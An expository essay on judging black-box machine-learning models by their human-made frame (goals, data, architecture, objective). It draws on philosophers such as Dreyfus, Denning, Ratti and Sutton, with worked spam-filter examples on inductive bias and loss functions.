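# Judging black-box AI models by the assumptions their researchers built around them

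## What the argument claims

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Email services use such models to sort mail, banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and chatbots run on very large ones. Many of them are black boxes, which means that people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between. This makes it hard for courts, regulators, scientists and users to judge them. Philosophers, lawyers and essayists have argued in different forms that a critic can judge a model without seeing how it works, because people decided what it was for, what it would learn from and in what terms it would answer, and the critic can examine those decisions instead.

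### How a model is trained

*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024), a paper on how courts should treat technology, uses a spam filter as an example. A development team collects thousands of emails, each labeled 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate mail. The team also picks an architecture, the general shape of the mathematical function that will turn an email into a score between 0 and 1. In a neural network, the function consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple curve and sends the result to the next layer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains that an architecture defines a family of possible functions, and each setting of the weights specifies one of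 them.

The weights usually start at random values, so the first scores are worthless. Training improves them by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the scores lie from the labels. With the squared loss, a spam message (label 1) that gets a score of 0.3 contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the same message at 0.9 contributes only 0.01. For n emails x with labels y, the training program computes the average

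R(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

where w stands for all the weights together and f(xᵢ; w) is the score of email i. The program then works out which small change to each weight would lower R, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats the step many times over. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. The general name for the quantity that training pushes down or up is the objective. It is a prediction error here, and in other kinds of training it is a reward. At the end the team tries the filter on a test set, emails that played no part in training. A filter that does well goes into service. If it does badly, the team changes some settings and trains again.

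### Why the internals are opaque

The team can print out every weight in the finished filter, but the printout will not explain why a genuine message from a bank scored 0.97. The weights act jointly, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others, and what the network has learned about an urgent tone, for example, may not correspond to any single weight. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and their purpose as well as on the system. The engineer who has to repair the filter needs different knowledge from the customer whose invoice disappeared, and a complete list of weights may not help either of them.

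Stein and Raidl separate two kinds of ignorance. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world the finished function relies on. Learning opacity is not understanding how the weights developed during training. It remains even when researchers have full access to the process and can record every adjustment. They are still surprised, for example, by networks that fit noisy training data perfectly yet do well on new cases. This matters for any attempt to judge a model by how people made it, because the makers do not understand part of that process either.

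### The frame

The frame is the set of choices that people make around a learned model. For the spam filter it might look like this:

| Part of the frame | What it is | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What people want the model for | Keeping unwanted mail out of the inbox |
| Task definition | The exact job, as permitted inputs and outputs | Giving each message one of two labels |
| Symbol system | The fixed units in which the model receives and gives information | Pieces of words going in, "spam" or "not spam" coming out |
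| Training data | The examples, including the target, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict | Old emails, with users' clicks on "report spam" as the target |
| Architecture | The family of functions from which training selects one | The number and arrangement of units |
| Objective | The quantity that training lowers or raises, a numerical stand-in for the goal | The average squared loss |

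A reader can learn a good deal from the right-hand column alone, without looking at the weights. With only two labels, the filter has no way to mark a newsletter that somebody signed up for and no longer wants, whatever its weights are. If the filter takes only text as input, a fraudulent offer inside a picture will not affect the score. A click on "report spam" is an imperfect record of unwanted mail, since some people use the button to unsubscribe.

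### Two senses of "judge"

Critics who make such remarks start from the choices that frame a model and use them to predict its behaviour or criticise it. The essay *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) does this on a large scale. It argues that because bureaucracies manage the machines and bureaucratic assumptions guide their design, nobody should be surprised when the machines turn out as impersonal as bureaucracies.

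Judging can also mean grading, which is measuring a model's results against the standard of success its researchers adopted. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from cancer research. Biologists cannot turn a large tumour-classifying model into an explanation of how cancer works, but they can check its classifications against clinical and laboratory measures. *Transparency as design publicity* gives a moral rationale for this kind of grading, drawn from John Rawls's view that institutions are justified by their general tendencies rather than case by case. Even when an algorithm is inscrutable, its overall performance shows whether it meets its design goals.

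A model's grade depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Suppose 1,000 test messages include 100 pieces of spam. Filter A catches 60 of them and blocks no legitimate mail. Filter B catches 95 but also blocks 25 legitimate messages. B makes fewer total errors (30 against 40), but A is the better filter if no legitimate message may be blocked. Ratti makes the same point about the F-beta measure, a common score for which somebody has to decide how much weight to give precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

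The two kinds of judgement can differ. A filter may score very well by its makers' standard while a critic rightly objects to that standard or to the labels behind it. The team also can't work out the filter's score from the standard alone. It needs test results for that, whereas it can make a prediction from the frame before training begins.

### The premises, and what would defeat them

Ratti comes closest to stating the argument in full, in reply to Humphreys. Humphreys held that the computer, and not its users, constructs the details of a network's internal representations, and that machine learning can therefore push people out of the centre of science. Ratti answers that opacity covers only a part of the system. People define the problem, gather and clean the data, choose the measures of success and make the training decisions, and others can evaluate all of this however obscure the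 internals remain. The quarrel is older than today's models, but its current form comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every learned model takes shape inside choices that people made.
2. Those choices shape how the model behaves.
3. People can examine the choices without reading the model's internals.

Therefore people can judge the model by its frame.

Premise 1 would fail if some learned model depended on nobody's choices, which is hard to imagine. Even when a program searches automatically for the best training settings, somebody has chosen where it searches and what counts as better. A more serious worry is that these choices may involve few assumptions about the subject being modelled. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that building an accurate model requires no theory of its subject, only mathematical and engineering decisions.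 They imagine a network that finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain images, which an engineer then retrains to detect arthritis in knee images without thinking about either disease. If they are right, premise 1 still stands, but a critic who examines the engineer's decisions for assumptions about disease will find mostly facts about image formats.

Premise 2 would fail only if behaviour did not depend on the choices, or depended mainly on something else. It might depend mainly on the random starting weights, since Stein and Raidl argue that the course of training is sensitive to them. On the data, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* holds that learning algorithms respond so strongly to tiny changes in the training set, even to the order of the examples, that nobody can in practice predict the final state of the model from its data. This supports the premise, because it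 means that the data matter a great deal, but it also weakens the conclusion, because someone could read every training email and still be unable to say what the emails had produced. If "final state" means the weights, though, it weakens the conclusion less, since two filters with different weights can sort the same mail in the same way.

Lawyers have done the most to support premise 3. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that disclosing a system's objectives or its training data permits meaningful scrutiny even when the system is technically inscrutable. Deliberate secrecy often prevents that scrutiny. Companies and agencies cite trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system, and Cofone and Strandburg warn that these reasons can also be used to hide bad decisions. Courts do not always challenge them. Selbst and colleagues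 discuss *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court acknowledged that the tool might contain errors and allowed judges to use it so long as the score did not determine the sentence, but it did not question how the maker had designed it.

A disclosure rule could remove that obstacle, but it would not help with faults in the frame that can be discovered only through the model. Ratti describes shortcuts, in which a network reaches high accuracy by relying on something irrelevant. For example, it may separate cancer from non-cancer using non-medical information left in the images by mistake. Scientists find such information hard to anticipate, even though it is visible in the training data.

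### Chosen and inherited assumptions

The "choices" in premise 1 are often made without deliberation. Suppose the spam team downloads a public collection of emails that office workers at one company labelled ten years ago. The team thereby adopts those workers' idea of unwanted mail, probably without noticing. Termine and colleagues use the term "theory-infection" for the scientific version of this, in which curators organise a database by the concepts of their field and the model inherits those concepts, although the engineers who built it never used them.

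Software passes on assumptions in the same way. Selbst and colleagues give the example of scikit-learn, a popular free library that lets a programmer train a classifier in two lines of code. The library treats the training data as correct and supplies default values for settings the programmer leaves alone. A programmer who accepts the defaults therefore adopts someone else's judgement of what is reasonable. They add that, over time, people stop seeing these choices as decisions.

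*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), an investigation of why machine-learning practitioners get confused about assumptions, proposes treating each assumption as a premise in an argument. This helps uncover inherited assumptions, because it leads a critic to ask what each one supports. For example, the inference from a low error rate to a good filter depends on "the labels are right", which is easy to mistake for a harmless background fact. Inherited assumptions do not refute the argument, since a person made each of them at some point. They do make premise 3 harder to establish, because a critic who interviews only the team will miss a large part of the frame.

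### A weak reading and a strong one

The conclusion can be read weakly, as claiming that knowing the frame of assumptions around a model lets people predict some of what it will do and raise sound objections. A stronger reading is that the frame determines what the model does, so someone who knew the frame completely would learn nothing more by examining the model's internals.

The weak and strong readings need very different support. A few successful predictions are enough to establish the weak reading, and the newsletter that fits neither label is already one. A single pair of models with the same frame but different behaviour on cases that matter refutes the strong reading, and researchers have trained such pairs. The strong reading also doesn't follow from the premises, because shaping behaviour is weaker than determining it. Anyone defending that reading would first need to strengthen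 premise 2.

Few people defend the strong reading. Ratti claims that scientists have "at least partial" control, and *All Boxes Are Black* says only that "much of" how machines work comes from the circumstances people choose for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, rejects the strong reading: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The disagreement is about how much of the behaviour people care about follows from the frame, and how much only the internals or further tests can reveal.

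### What interpretability research tries to do

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal activity and intervenes on it, for instance by switching off one component of the spam filter and checking whether the scores change. Barez and colleagues give the main reason for doing this, which is that two models can produce the same outputs by very different means. One filter may respond to the content of a fraudulent offer and another to a style of address that happened to accompany spam in the training emails, and their test scores may match until the spammers change their style. Researchers look for features, which are units of internal activity that they take to stand for something, and for the connections through which features produce an output. This work also rests on assumptions.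 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies a guiding belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, and adds that the field's core assumptions often remain implicit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and finds human theory at every stage, from the way researchers pose the problem to the meaning they assign to what they find, as when a researcher labels one of the spam filter's features "urgency".

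## Whether learning frees a system from its designers' assumptions

Premise 1 needed no argument when programmers wrote AI by hand. An expert system, the best-known kind of AI program in the 1980s, consisted of rules its designers had written, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", so anyone could read the designers' assumptions in them. A learned model has no such rules, and several people have hoped that learning would also free machines from the limits of their makers' understanding. If it did, a critic of the makers' assumptions could say little about the machine.

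### What a designer cannot write down

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, one of the most admired programs of the hand-written era, which moved simulated blocks in response to English-like commands. He later criticized the whole approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that prejudice can be a fault in someone's view of the world, but it is also the background a person needs to interpret anything, and nobody can make all of it explicit. A programmer can put only explicit beliefs into rules, so the program will always lack some of what its designer relies on.

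Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, calls this lack blindness and traces it to the difference between acting and describing an action. Skilled people mostly respond to events without deliberating. An observer can describe what they did, but the description leaves out part of the skill. The rules of an expert system are such descriptions. Denning imagines a medical diagnosis program written before anyone understood the immune system. It would have no rules for immune diseases, because its designers had no words for them. Medical researchers who encountered such a disease could notice that something did not fit and investigate, but the program could not. In his view, pooling the rules of many expert systems would not help, because combining known solutions does not remove a blind spot that all the designers share.

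The diagnosis program is a good example of how to judge a system by the assumptions built around it. A reader who knew only when the program was written could predict a class of its mistakes.

A designer's choice of what to describe can also cause blindness. A designer who describes office email between two colleagues as messages and acknowledgements will build a program that delivers messages and confirms receipt. Denning reports that Flores starts instead from what the colleagues commit themselves to, and a program designed that way tracks requests, offers, promises and reports of completion. Both programs can carry the same text, but only the second can show a user which promises are still open.

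The vocabulary of AI research made such choices hard to notice. "Plan", for instance, had the technical meaning of a stored sequence of steps that a program assembles and carries out, but it also kept its everyday meaning. Researchers could call any orderly behaviour planning, including washing the dishes, and then assume that a stored sequence of steps produced it. If someone suggested that people get through most of a morning without plans, it sounded to these researchers like a claim that people's behaviour had no order. A researcher who switches from writing rules to training networks may keep the same vocabulary, and will then choose tasks and examples in its terms.

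Denning thought learning could solve much of this problem. His example was a robot built to hit home runs in baseball. A designer who thinks of the job as problem-solving will give the robot sensors to measure each pitch, a computer to work out the ball's path and rules for choosing a swing. But professional players might report that "the ball was just hanging in the air", which is useless as a rule. Denning therefore proposed a robot that swings at pitches, observes its own results and builds up experience until it hits home runs regularly. He added that speech recognition researchers were making progress with systems that learned from speech samples, after rule-based systems had failed.

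A robot that learned to bat through practice would not be limited by its designer's idea of a good swing, because nobody would have to describe one. Its designer would still decide that it should aim for home runs, although a team sometimes needs a short hit more. The designer would also decide how its arms could move and what its cameras would record. If the cameras were too slow to capture the ball's spin, the robot could practise for years without learning to respond to it.

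### Dreyfus on networks that learn

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked rule-based AI since 1965 and was glad when neural networks displaced it. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he credits neural networks with undermining the old philosophical belief that nobody can act intelligently in an area without a theory of it. A network learns from examples, so no one has to state the theory.

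Others had expected machines to go beyond their programmers well before this. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, rejected the belief that computers can do only what they are programmed to do. He argued that programmers must follow a programming language's grammar exactly but are free to choose what to express in it. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, went further. He thought it was possible to build a system that evolves some ability without anyone first working out what logical structure the ability requires. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quote him on this in an essay reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of the computing journal Informatica.

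Dreyfus accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes the system independent. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, much of which he worked out with his brother, he looks for places where the designers' understanding re-enters the system, such as the input. A network that learns chess receives each position as a list of pieces and squares, so someone has already decided what a position consists of.

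Designers' assumptions also enter through the choice of examples. In supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer, Dreyfus holds that the intelligence belongs to the person who decides which cases are good examples. The network only stores that person's judgement in the strengths of its connections. It also cannot detect when what it has learned no longer applies. His example is the oil crisis of 1973, when the OPEC countries upset the energy market. After a change like that, the trainers may not know which answers are correct, and they cannot retrain the network until they find out.

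Dreyfus's main argument concerns generalisation, the step from training examples to new cases. A designer counts a network as successful if it extends its answers to other cases of the same type, and Dreyfus asks what determines which cases are of the same type. By 1992, network designers had found that they could not expect human-like generalisations unless they restricted the possibilities in advance. So they specified a hypothesis space, the set of generalisations they would allow, and tried to design an architecture that could learn nothing outside it. The network could then generalise "only on the designer's terms". Dreyfus sees no harm in this for toy problems, where everyone agrees on what a reasonable generalisation is. But he argues that much of human intelligence lies in generalising differently in different contexts, which a network confined to one designer's set of responses could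 not do.

Dreyfus considers reinforcement learning as a way to free a system from its designers' assumptions. A system trained this way tries actions and receives a reward or penalty, so nobody has to supply the correct action for each situation. He reports that a program learned backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without experts telling it which positions were strong, and reached the level of a good human tournament player. Yet the programmer still has to write the rule that assigns the rewards. The rules of backgammon define winning, but Dreyfus points out that for the task of coping with ordinary human life, there is no simple objective answer to what deserves a reward at each step.

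### The tank story

Dreyfus illustrates the danger of unexpected generalisation with a story that people in machine learning still tell. The army wanted a network that could spot tanks hidden in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks and then, on a later day, with tanks partly behind the trees. The network learned to separate the two sets and also sorted photographs held out of training, but it failed on new pictures the researchers then took in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures without tanks came from a cloudy day and the pictures with tanks from a sunny one. The network had apparently learned to tell a forest with shadows from a forest without them.

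He names no researchers, cites no report and gives no date beyond the early days of the field, so the episode may never have happened and is not evidence of how often networks go wrong. But it accurately describes a possible fault, and the shortcuts Ratti describes in medical images are faults of the same kind.

The story fits Dreyfus's thesis less neatly than he suggests, though. The network's behaviour came from the frame, because somebody had taken the two sets of photographs in different weather, but it did not come from the researchers' beliefs, since they thought the sets differed in whether they showed tanks. A critic could have predicted the failure by asking when and how they took the photographs, but would have predicted a tank detector from their statement of purpose. Someone who judges a model by its frame therefore has to look at what the makers did as well as what they assumed,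 since the two can differ.

### The predictions that failed

The forecasts Dreyfus drew from this analysis were wrong. He wrote that the neural-network approach was probably getting its "deserved chance to fail", and he thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Neural networks now run chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject, and AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a Nobel Prize. In 1995 the guest editors of Informatica concluded that Dreyfus and Winograd had been right years earlier, and that verdict has held up well for hand-written AI.

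His mistake about networks bears on premise 1. He expected that designers would have to work out which generalisations are human-like and then build an architecture around them, but engineers mostly built in less. Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, turns this into a general rule in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over seventy years, researchers repeatedly put their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then held them back, and that the breakthroughs came from general methods that could use ever more computing power.

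Sutton's examples come from several fields. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. Twenty years later, Go programs followed the same course by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning has since reduced the role of human knowledge in that field further. In computer vision, researchers discarded methods that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. He advises researchers to build in only methods that can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered.

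This is the best historical case against the view that a machine's abilities come from its designers' understanding, but the designers still made assumptions. A Go program contains the rules of Go and a definition of winning. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so it can detect the same pattern in any corner. Designers who use convolution assume that useful visual patterns can appear anywhere in a picture. That assumption is much weaker than "objects are made of cylinders", and it holds for cats, tumours and street signs. It would be a poor one for a printed form on which the same mark means "yes" in one box and "no" in another, unless later parts of the network took account of position.

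Someone who judges a model by the assumptions built around it will find that these have become fewer and more general, but a simple calculation shows that they can never disappear entirely.

### Why examples alone are not enough

Suppose a spam filter uses only whether an email mentions money and whether the sender is unknown, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The training data contain three of the four possible inputs.

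| Mentions money | Unknown sender | Label in the data | Rule A: spam if at least one fact holds | Rule B: spam if exactly one fact holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (legitimate) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (spam) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (spam) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

Both rules fit the data perfectly, but they classify the unlabelled email differently. Adding a million more copies of the first three rows would not change that. Most people find rule A more sensible, but they are relying on knowledge about spam that is not in the table.

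A learning program has to output something for the last row, and its construction settles what. Take a single threshold unit, the basic part of a simple perceptron. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, it outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

for some threshold t. The first row requires an output of 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. The second row requires w₂ > t, and the third requires w₁ > t. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and because t is not negative, 2t is at least t. The unit must therefore output 1 for the unlabelled email, whatever weights the training settles on. Now take a program that can learn only rules of the form "spam if an odd number of the chosen facts hold". To fit the second and third rows it has to choose both facts, and it then outputs 0 for the last row. The two programs saw the same data. Their inductive biases, the preferences that make a learner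 pick one generalisation over others that fit equally well, account for the whole difference.

Real problems have the same gap on a larger scale. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each email, there are 1,024 possible emails. If the team labels 1,000 of them, there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways to label the remaining 24, all of which agree with the training data.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, give this a general form. Suppose that each input is labelled 0 or 1, that every possible labelling of all the inputs is equally probable, and that the training labels contain no errors. For each unseen input, half of the labellings that fit the training data give it a 1 and half give it a 0, so any prediction is right in half of them. Every learner, including one that tosses a coin, therefore has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen inputs. In *The Immortal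 Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) states the general result that no learning algorithm can outperform others across all learning environments if all environments are equally probable.

That condition limits what the theorem shows. Most of the possible labellings have no pattern, so treating them as equally probable amounts to assuming that the world is almost certainly patternless. Nobody has reason to believe this about email. If rule A had a 90 per cent chance of being right about the last row, a learner that predicted spam would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the theorem would not apply. One algorithm can be much better than another in the real world. The theorem also does not specify what kind of assumption a learner needs. A general preference for simple rules would be enough if the world is fairly simple, and that preference need not contain any information about spam.

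Andrews calls the philosophical implications of the theorems "vexed" and admits to some artistic licence in using them. The theorems illustrate a point David Hume made in the eighteenth century, when he argued that no number of past sunrises makes it certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. To get from observed cases to unobserved ones, both people and programs have to add something that the observations do not supply.

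### Does the assumption have to be about the subject?

Andrews concludes that no use of machine learning in science can be free of theory, because learning from examples is a form of induction, and induction needs background concepts or assumptions. Andrews uses "theory" broadly to mean any knowledge or prior conception of the thing under study. It enters when people formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and evaluate the results. The opposing view, which Andrews calls the theory-free ideal, is common among scientists. For example, a 2019 publication from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard way to apply machine learning as searching for hidden patterns without considering where the data came from or what is already known.

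Andrews uses two case studies to show what is lost in pursuing this ideal. The successful case is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids in its chain. Its makers used biological knowledge throughout. Biologists had noticed that when a change at one position in the chain tends to accompany a change at a distant position, the two positions may touch in the folded protein. The network therefore receives an alignment of related sequences, which contains evidence of these joint changes, along with the known structures of a few similar proteins. Its architecture passes information back and forth between the alignment and a representation of how pairs of amino acids relate. The loss gives substantial weight to whether the amino acids point in the right direction, and in a later stage of training it also penalises chemical bonds with impossible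 geometry. Scientists tested the network's predictions against structures obtained by experiment.

The failure comes from single-cell transcriptomics, which measures how active thousands of genes are in each of many cells. Researchers often use a standard statistical method to reduce these measurements to a few dozen numbers per cell, then use a program such as t-SNE or UMAP to place each cell as a dot on a flat plot. Biologists interpret clusters of dots as groups of similar cells. Supporters say the procedure is driven by data and free of human bias. In 2021, the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape whose structure they already knew. Nobody could have recovered the original structure from the UMAP plot, which also showed groupings that did not exist.

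Elementary geometry makes some distortion unavoidable. Three dots on a page can all be equally far from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. If four types of cell differ from one another to the same degree, every flat plot must put some of them too close together or too far apart. A critic can know this from the choice of two dimensions, before seeing any data. Chari and Pachter recommend that researchers decide in advance which features of the data matter for their question and choose a method that preserves them.

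The cases support the advice to use theory better than the claim that nobody can do without it. One success with a lot of theory and one failure with little are compatible with successes elsewhere that used almost none. The plotting procedure did contain assumptions about distance and the number of dimensions, but it would be a stretch to call them a theory of cells. Termine and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier work by Andrews switches between "machine learning should use theory" and "machine learning necessarily uses theory".

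Their own claim that building a model needs no theory of its subject depends on two distinctions. First, they restrict "theory" to "domain-theory", meaning the models, laws, vocabulary and background commitments of the science in which people apply the model. This excludes statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from data. Second, they separate building a model from using it. An activity is "theory-indifferent" if people can do it without referring to domain-theory, even if they sometimes choose to.

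For contrast, Termine and colleagues describe the SIR model, which epidemiologists use to follow the spread of an infection. In its simplest form it consists of three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and removed (through recovery or death), β is the rate of infection and γ the rate of removal. Each term expresses a belief about disease. The product SI appears because a susceptible person has to meet an infected one to catch the disease. No term moves people from R back to S, because the model's designers assumed that recovered people were immune. Only the values of β and γ come from data, and someone who knew nothing about infection could not have written the equations.

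An engineer can train a network without expertise in its subject. Gradient descent requires only the slope of the loss, and the engineer can choose a convolutional architecture because the inputs are images, whether they show moles or cats. In psychiatric research, scientists used to choose measurements from brain scans by hand, such as cortical thickness, because they knew these mattered for particular disorders. Convolutional networks construct their own measurements from the raw images, and these may mean nothing to a specialist.

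AlphaFold 2 looks like a counterexample to the idea that learning frees a system from its designers' assumptions. Termine and colleagues agree that its design draws heavily on biology, but they treat this as theory that its makers used without strictly needing it. Neither they nor Andrews compares AlphaFold 2 with a network trained on the same proteins without the biological design, which would be the obvious way to test how much the theory contributed.

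Much of this dispute is over what to call a theoretical assumption. Andrews counts choosing a class of models in advance as one. Termine and colleagues would call the same choice engineering, unless someone made it for reasons drawn from the science. Both sides could agree on every fact about the threshold unit, including its output for the fourth email, and still disagree about whether its designer had a theory. They do agree that using a model requires domain knowledge. A network may give a brain scan a score of 0.8, but deciding what a doctor should do about that score requires knowledge of Alzheimer's disease.

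They do disagree about data. Termine and colleagues accept that scientific concepts pass into a model through its training data, but they treat collecting and labelling data as a step before model-building, because other people usually do that work and many models may share one dataset. This may accurately describe who does what, but premise 1 still applies, because it covers the choices that anyone made around the model. For example, the engineer who adapts the brain-scan network to knees can ignore arthritis only because someone else has already decided which knees have it.

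Termine and colleagues claim that models built without domain theory can reach the best accuracy, but they measure accuracy on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. That accuracy may not hold on knee scans from a hospital with different machines or patients. Some of the researchers they cite believe that explicit domain knowledge makes models more reliable in those conditions. Termine and colleagues leave that question open. Because they think people don't have to build theory into their models, they suggest that philosophers should now ask whether people ought to.

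### From "some assumption" to "the researchers' assumption"

Every learner needs an inductive bias, but the researchers' beliefs need not govern what it learns. An engineer may choose the threshold unit only because it takes little compute to run. The resulting filter will mark the fourth email as spam even though the engineer has never thought about emails that both mention money and come from strangers. That result follows from the engineer's choice of unit, not from any belief about spam, so questioning the engineer about spam would not reveal it.

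Three lines of algebra were enough to get from the threshold unit's design to its behaviour, but the gap is wider for large networks. A large network's architecture permits an enormous range of functions, and learning opacity, in Stein and Raidl's sense, keeps researchers from explaining why training produces one of them and not another. People's choices of architecture and training procedure presumably have much to do with why these networks generalise in some ways rather than others. But the people who made those choices did not decide on this tendency and often cannot describe it. Dreyfus's phrase "only on the designer's terms" therefore fits large networks less well than the networks of 1992, whose designers tried to specify the allowed generalisations.

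People select training data, and their concepts affect how they record them, but what the data contain also depends on the world. Biologists chose which proteins to study but not how those proteins fold, and a measurement could prove their expectations wrong. People gave the backgammon program rules and a reward, and it learned on its own which positions were worth having.

Denning's diagnosis program shows how the two contributions can combine. Suppose it had learned from thousands of patients' records instead of following rules. The doctors who wrote the records had no name for an immune disorder, so the program could not produce that diagnosis, however many records it had. It might still learn that patients with a certain mixture of symptoms tend to relapse, because that pattern would be in the records whether or not anyone had noticed it. Learning would let the program find patterns its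 designers had missed, but it could still give only the diagnoses on their list.

A learner's assumptions matter most where examples are scarce or conditions have changed, as in the energy market after 1973. In the example with ten facts, each additional label halves the number of possible labellings, and once all 1,024 emails have labels, the only remaining assumptions are that the labels are right and will stay right. Critics who want to predict a model's mistakes from its frame should therefore look first at the kinds of case its makers left out of the data.

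Premise 1 still holds if it is a claim about choices. Nobody has built a learner without choosing its inputs, its examples, its possible outputs and what training should improve. The backgammon program shows that the premise would be false if it meant that makers' beliefs about a subject always determine what their models learn about it. How much a critic can infer from the choices depends on how tightly they constrain the learner. When the architecture allows only a few rules, the critic can sometimes calculate the model's behaviour, but when it allows almost any rule, the critic can learn much less from it and has to rely more on the examples the makers collected and the quantity they trained the model to improve.

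## How the goal and the target shape what a model does

Premise 2 is that people's choices shape how a model behaves. The objective supports this premise best, because training acts on that part of the frame directly. In simple cases, a critic can calculate the best possible answer from the objective and the data. Any model that does well enough in training must come close to that answer, whatever happens inside it.

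### What each loss rewards

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will spend in hospital next year and has identical information about five of them. Four will spend no days there and one will spend ten. The model has to predict the same number for all five, and the best number depends on how the team measures error. The team could use squared error, as in the spam filter, or absolute error, which is the size of the gap between prediction and outcome.

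| Prediction for all five patients | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 20 | 2 |
| 2 days | 16 | 3.2 |
| 5 days | 25 | 5 |
| 10 days | 80 | 8 |

Suppose four of five patients stay 0 days in hospital and the fifth stays 10. If a model must make the same prediction for all five, squared error is lowest at 2, the mean, and absolute error is lowest at 0, the median (the middle value). Predicting 2 for every patient gives a hospital the right total for planning its beds, although no patient will stay two days. Predicting 0 is exactly right for four patients but misses the only one who needs a bed.

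The same holds for any list of outcomes. For outcomes y₁ to yₙ and a single prediction c, the average squared error and its slope are

A(c) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)²

A′(c) = −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)

The slope of the squared error is zero only where the gaps above c and below c cancel out, which happens at the mean. With absolute error, raising c a little moves it closer to every outcome above it and farther, by the same amount, from every outcome below it. This reduces the total error only while more outcomes lie above c than below, so the best c is the median.

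With log loss, a third common choice, the model gives a probability to each possible outcome, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gives the ten-day stay a probability of q and no stay a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on the five patients is

L(q) = −0.8 log(1 − q) − 0.2 log q

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when q = 0.2, the true share of patients who stay ten days. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.01, where the model gives the long stay almost no probability and so has a large loss on the one patient who has it.

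Real models receive different information about different cases and can give each input its own answer. The best answer for an input x is then the mean, the median or the set of proportions among the cases that share that input. For squared error, statisticians write

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

which is the average outcome Y among cases whose input is x. In the spam filter, Y is 1 if the user reported the message and 0 otherwise. If users reported 30 of every 100 messages of some kind, the best score for that kind is 0.3 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. This is true of a neural network, a chain of yes-or-no questions and an enormous lookup table alike, so a critic who knows the loss and the reporting rate can work out the ideal score without asking which of them the team built.

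### What the result depends on

The calculation gives the behaviour of an ideal model. A real one will match it only if several conditions hold:

1. The new cases come from the training distribution. The result does not cover inputs that never occur there, where models with the same training loss can behave differently.
2. The team has enough data for the average loss on its examples to be close to the average over the whole distribution. If every training email is unique, a network can reach zero loss by memorising each label, and it will never output 0.3.
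3. The architecture allows the best answer, or something close to it. A single threshold unit cannot represent "spam if exactly one fact holds", however many examples it receives.
4. Training finds that answer and does not stop at a worse one.
5. The objective contains nothing else. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, and this pulls the model away from the pure loss-minimising answer.
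6. There is only one best answer. For the outcomes 0, 0, 10 and 10, every prediction from 0 to 10 has the same absolute error, so the loss does not settle which one the model gives.

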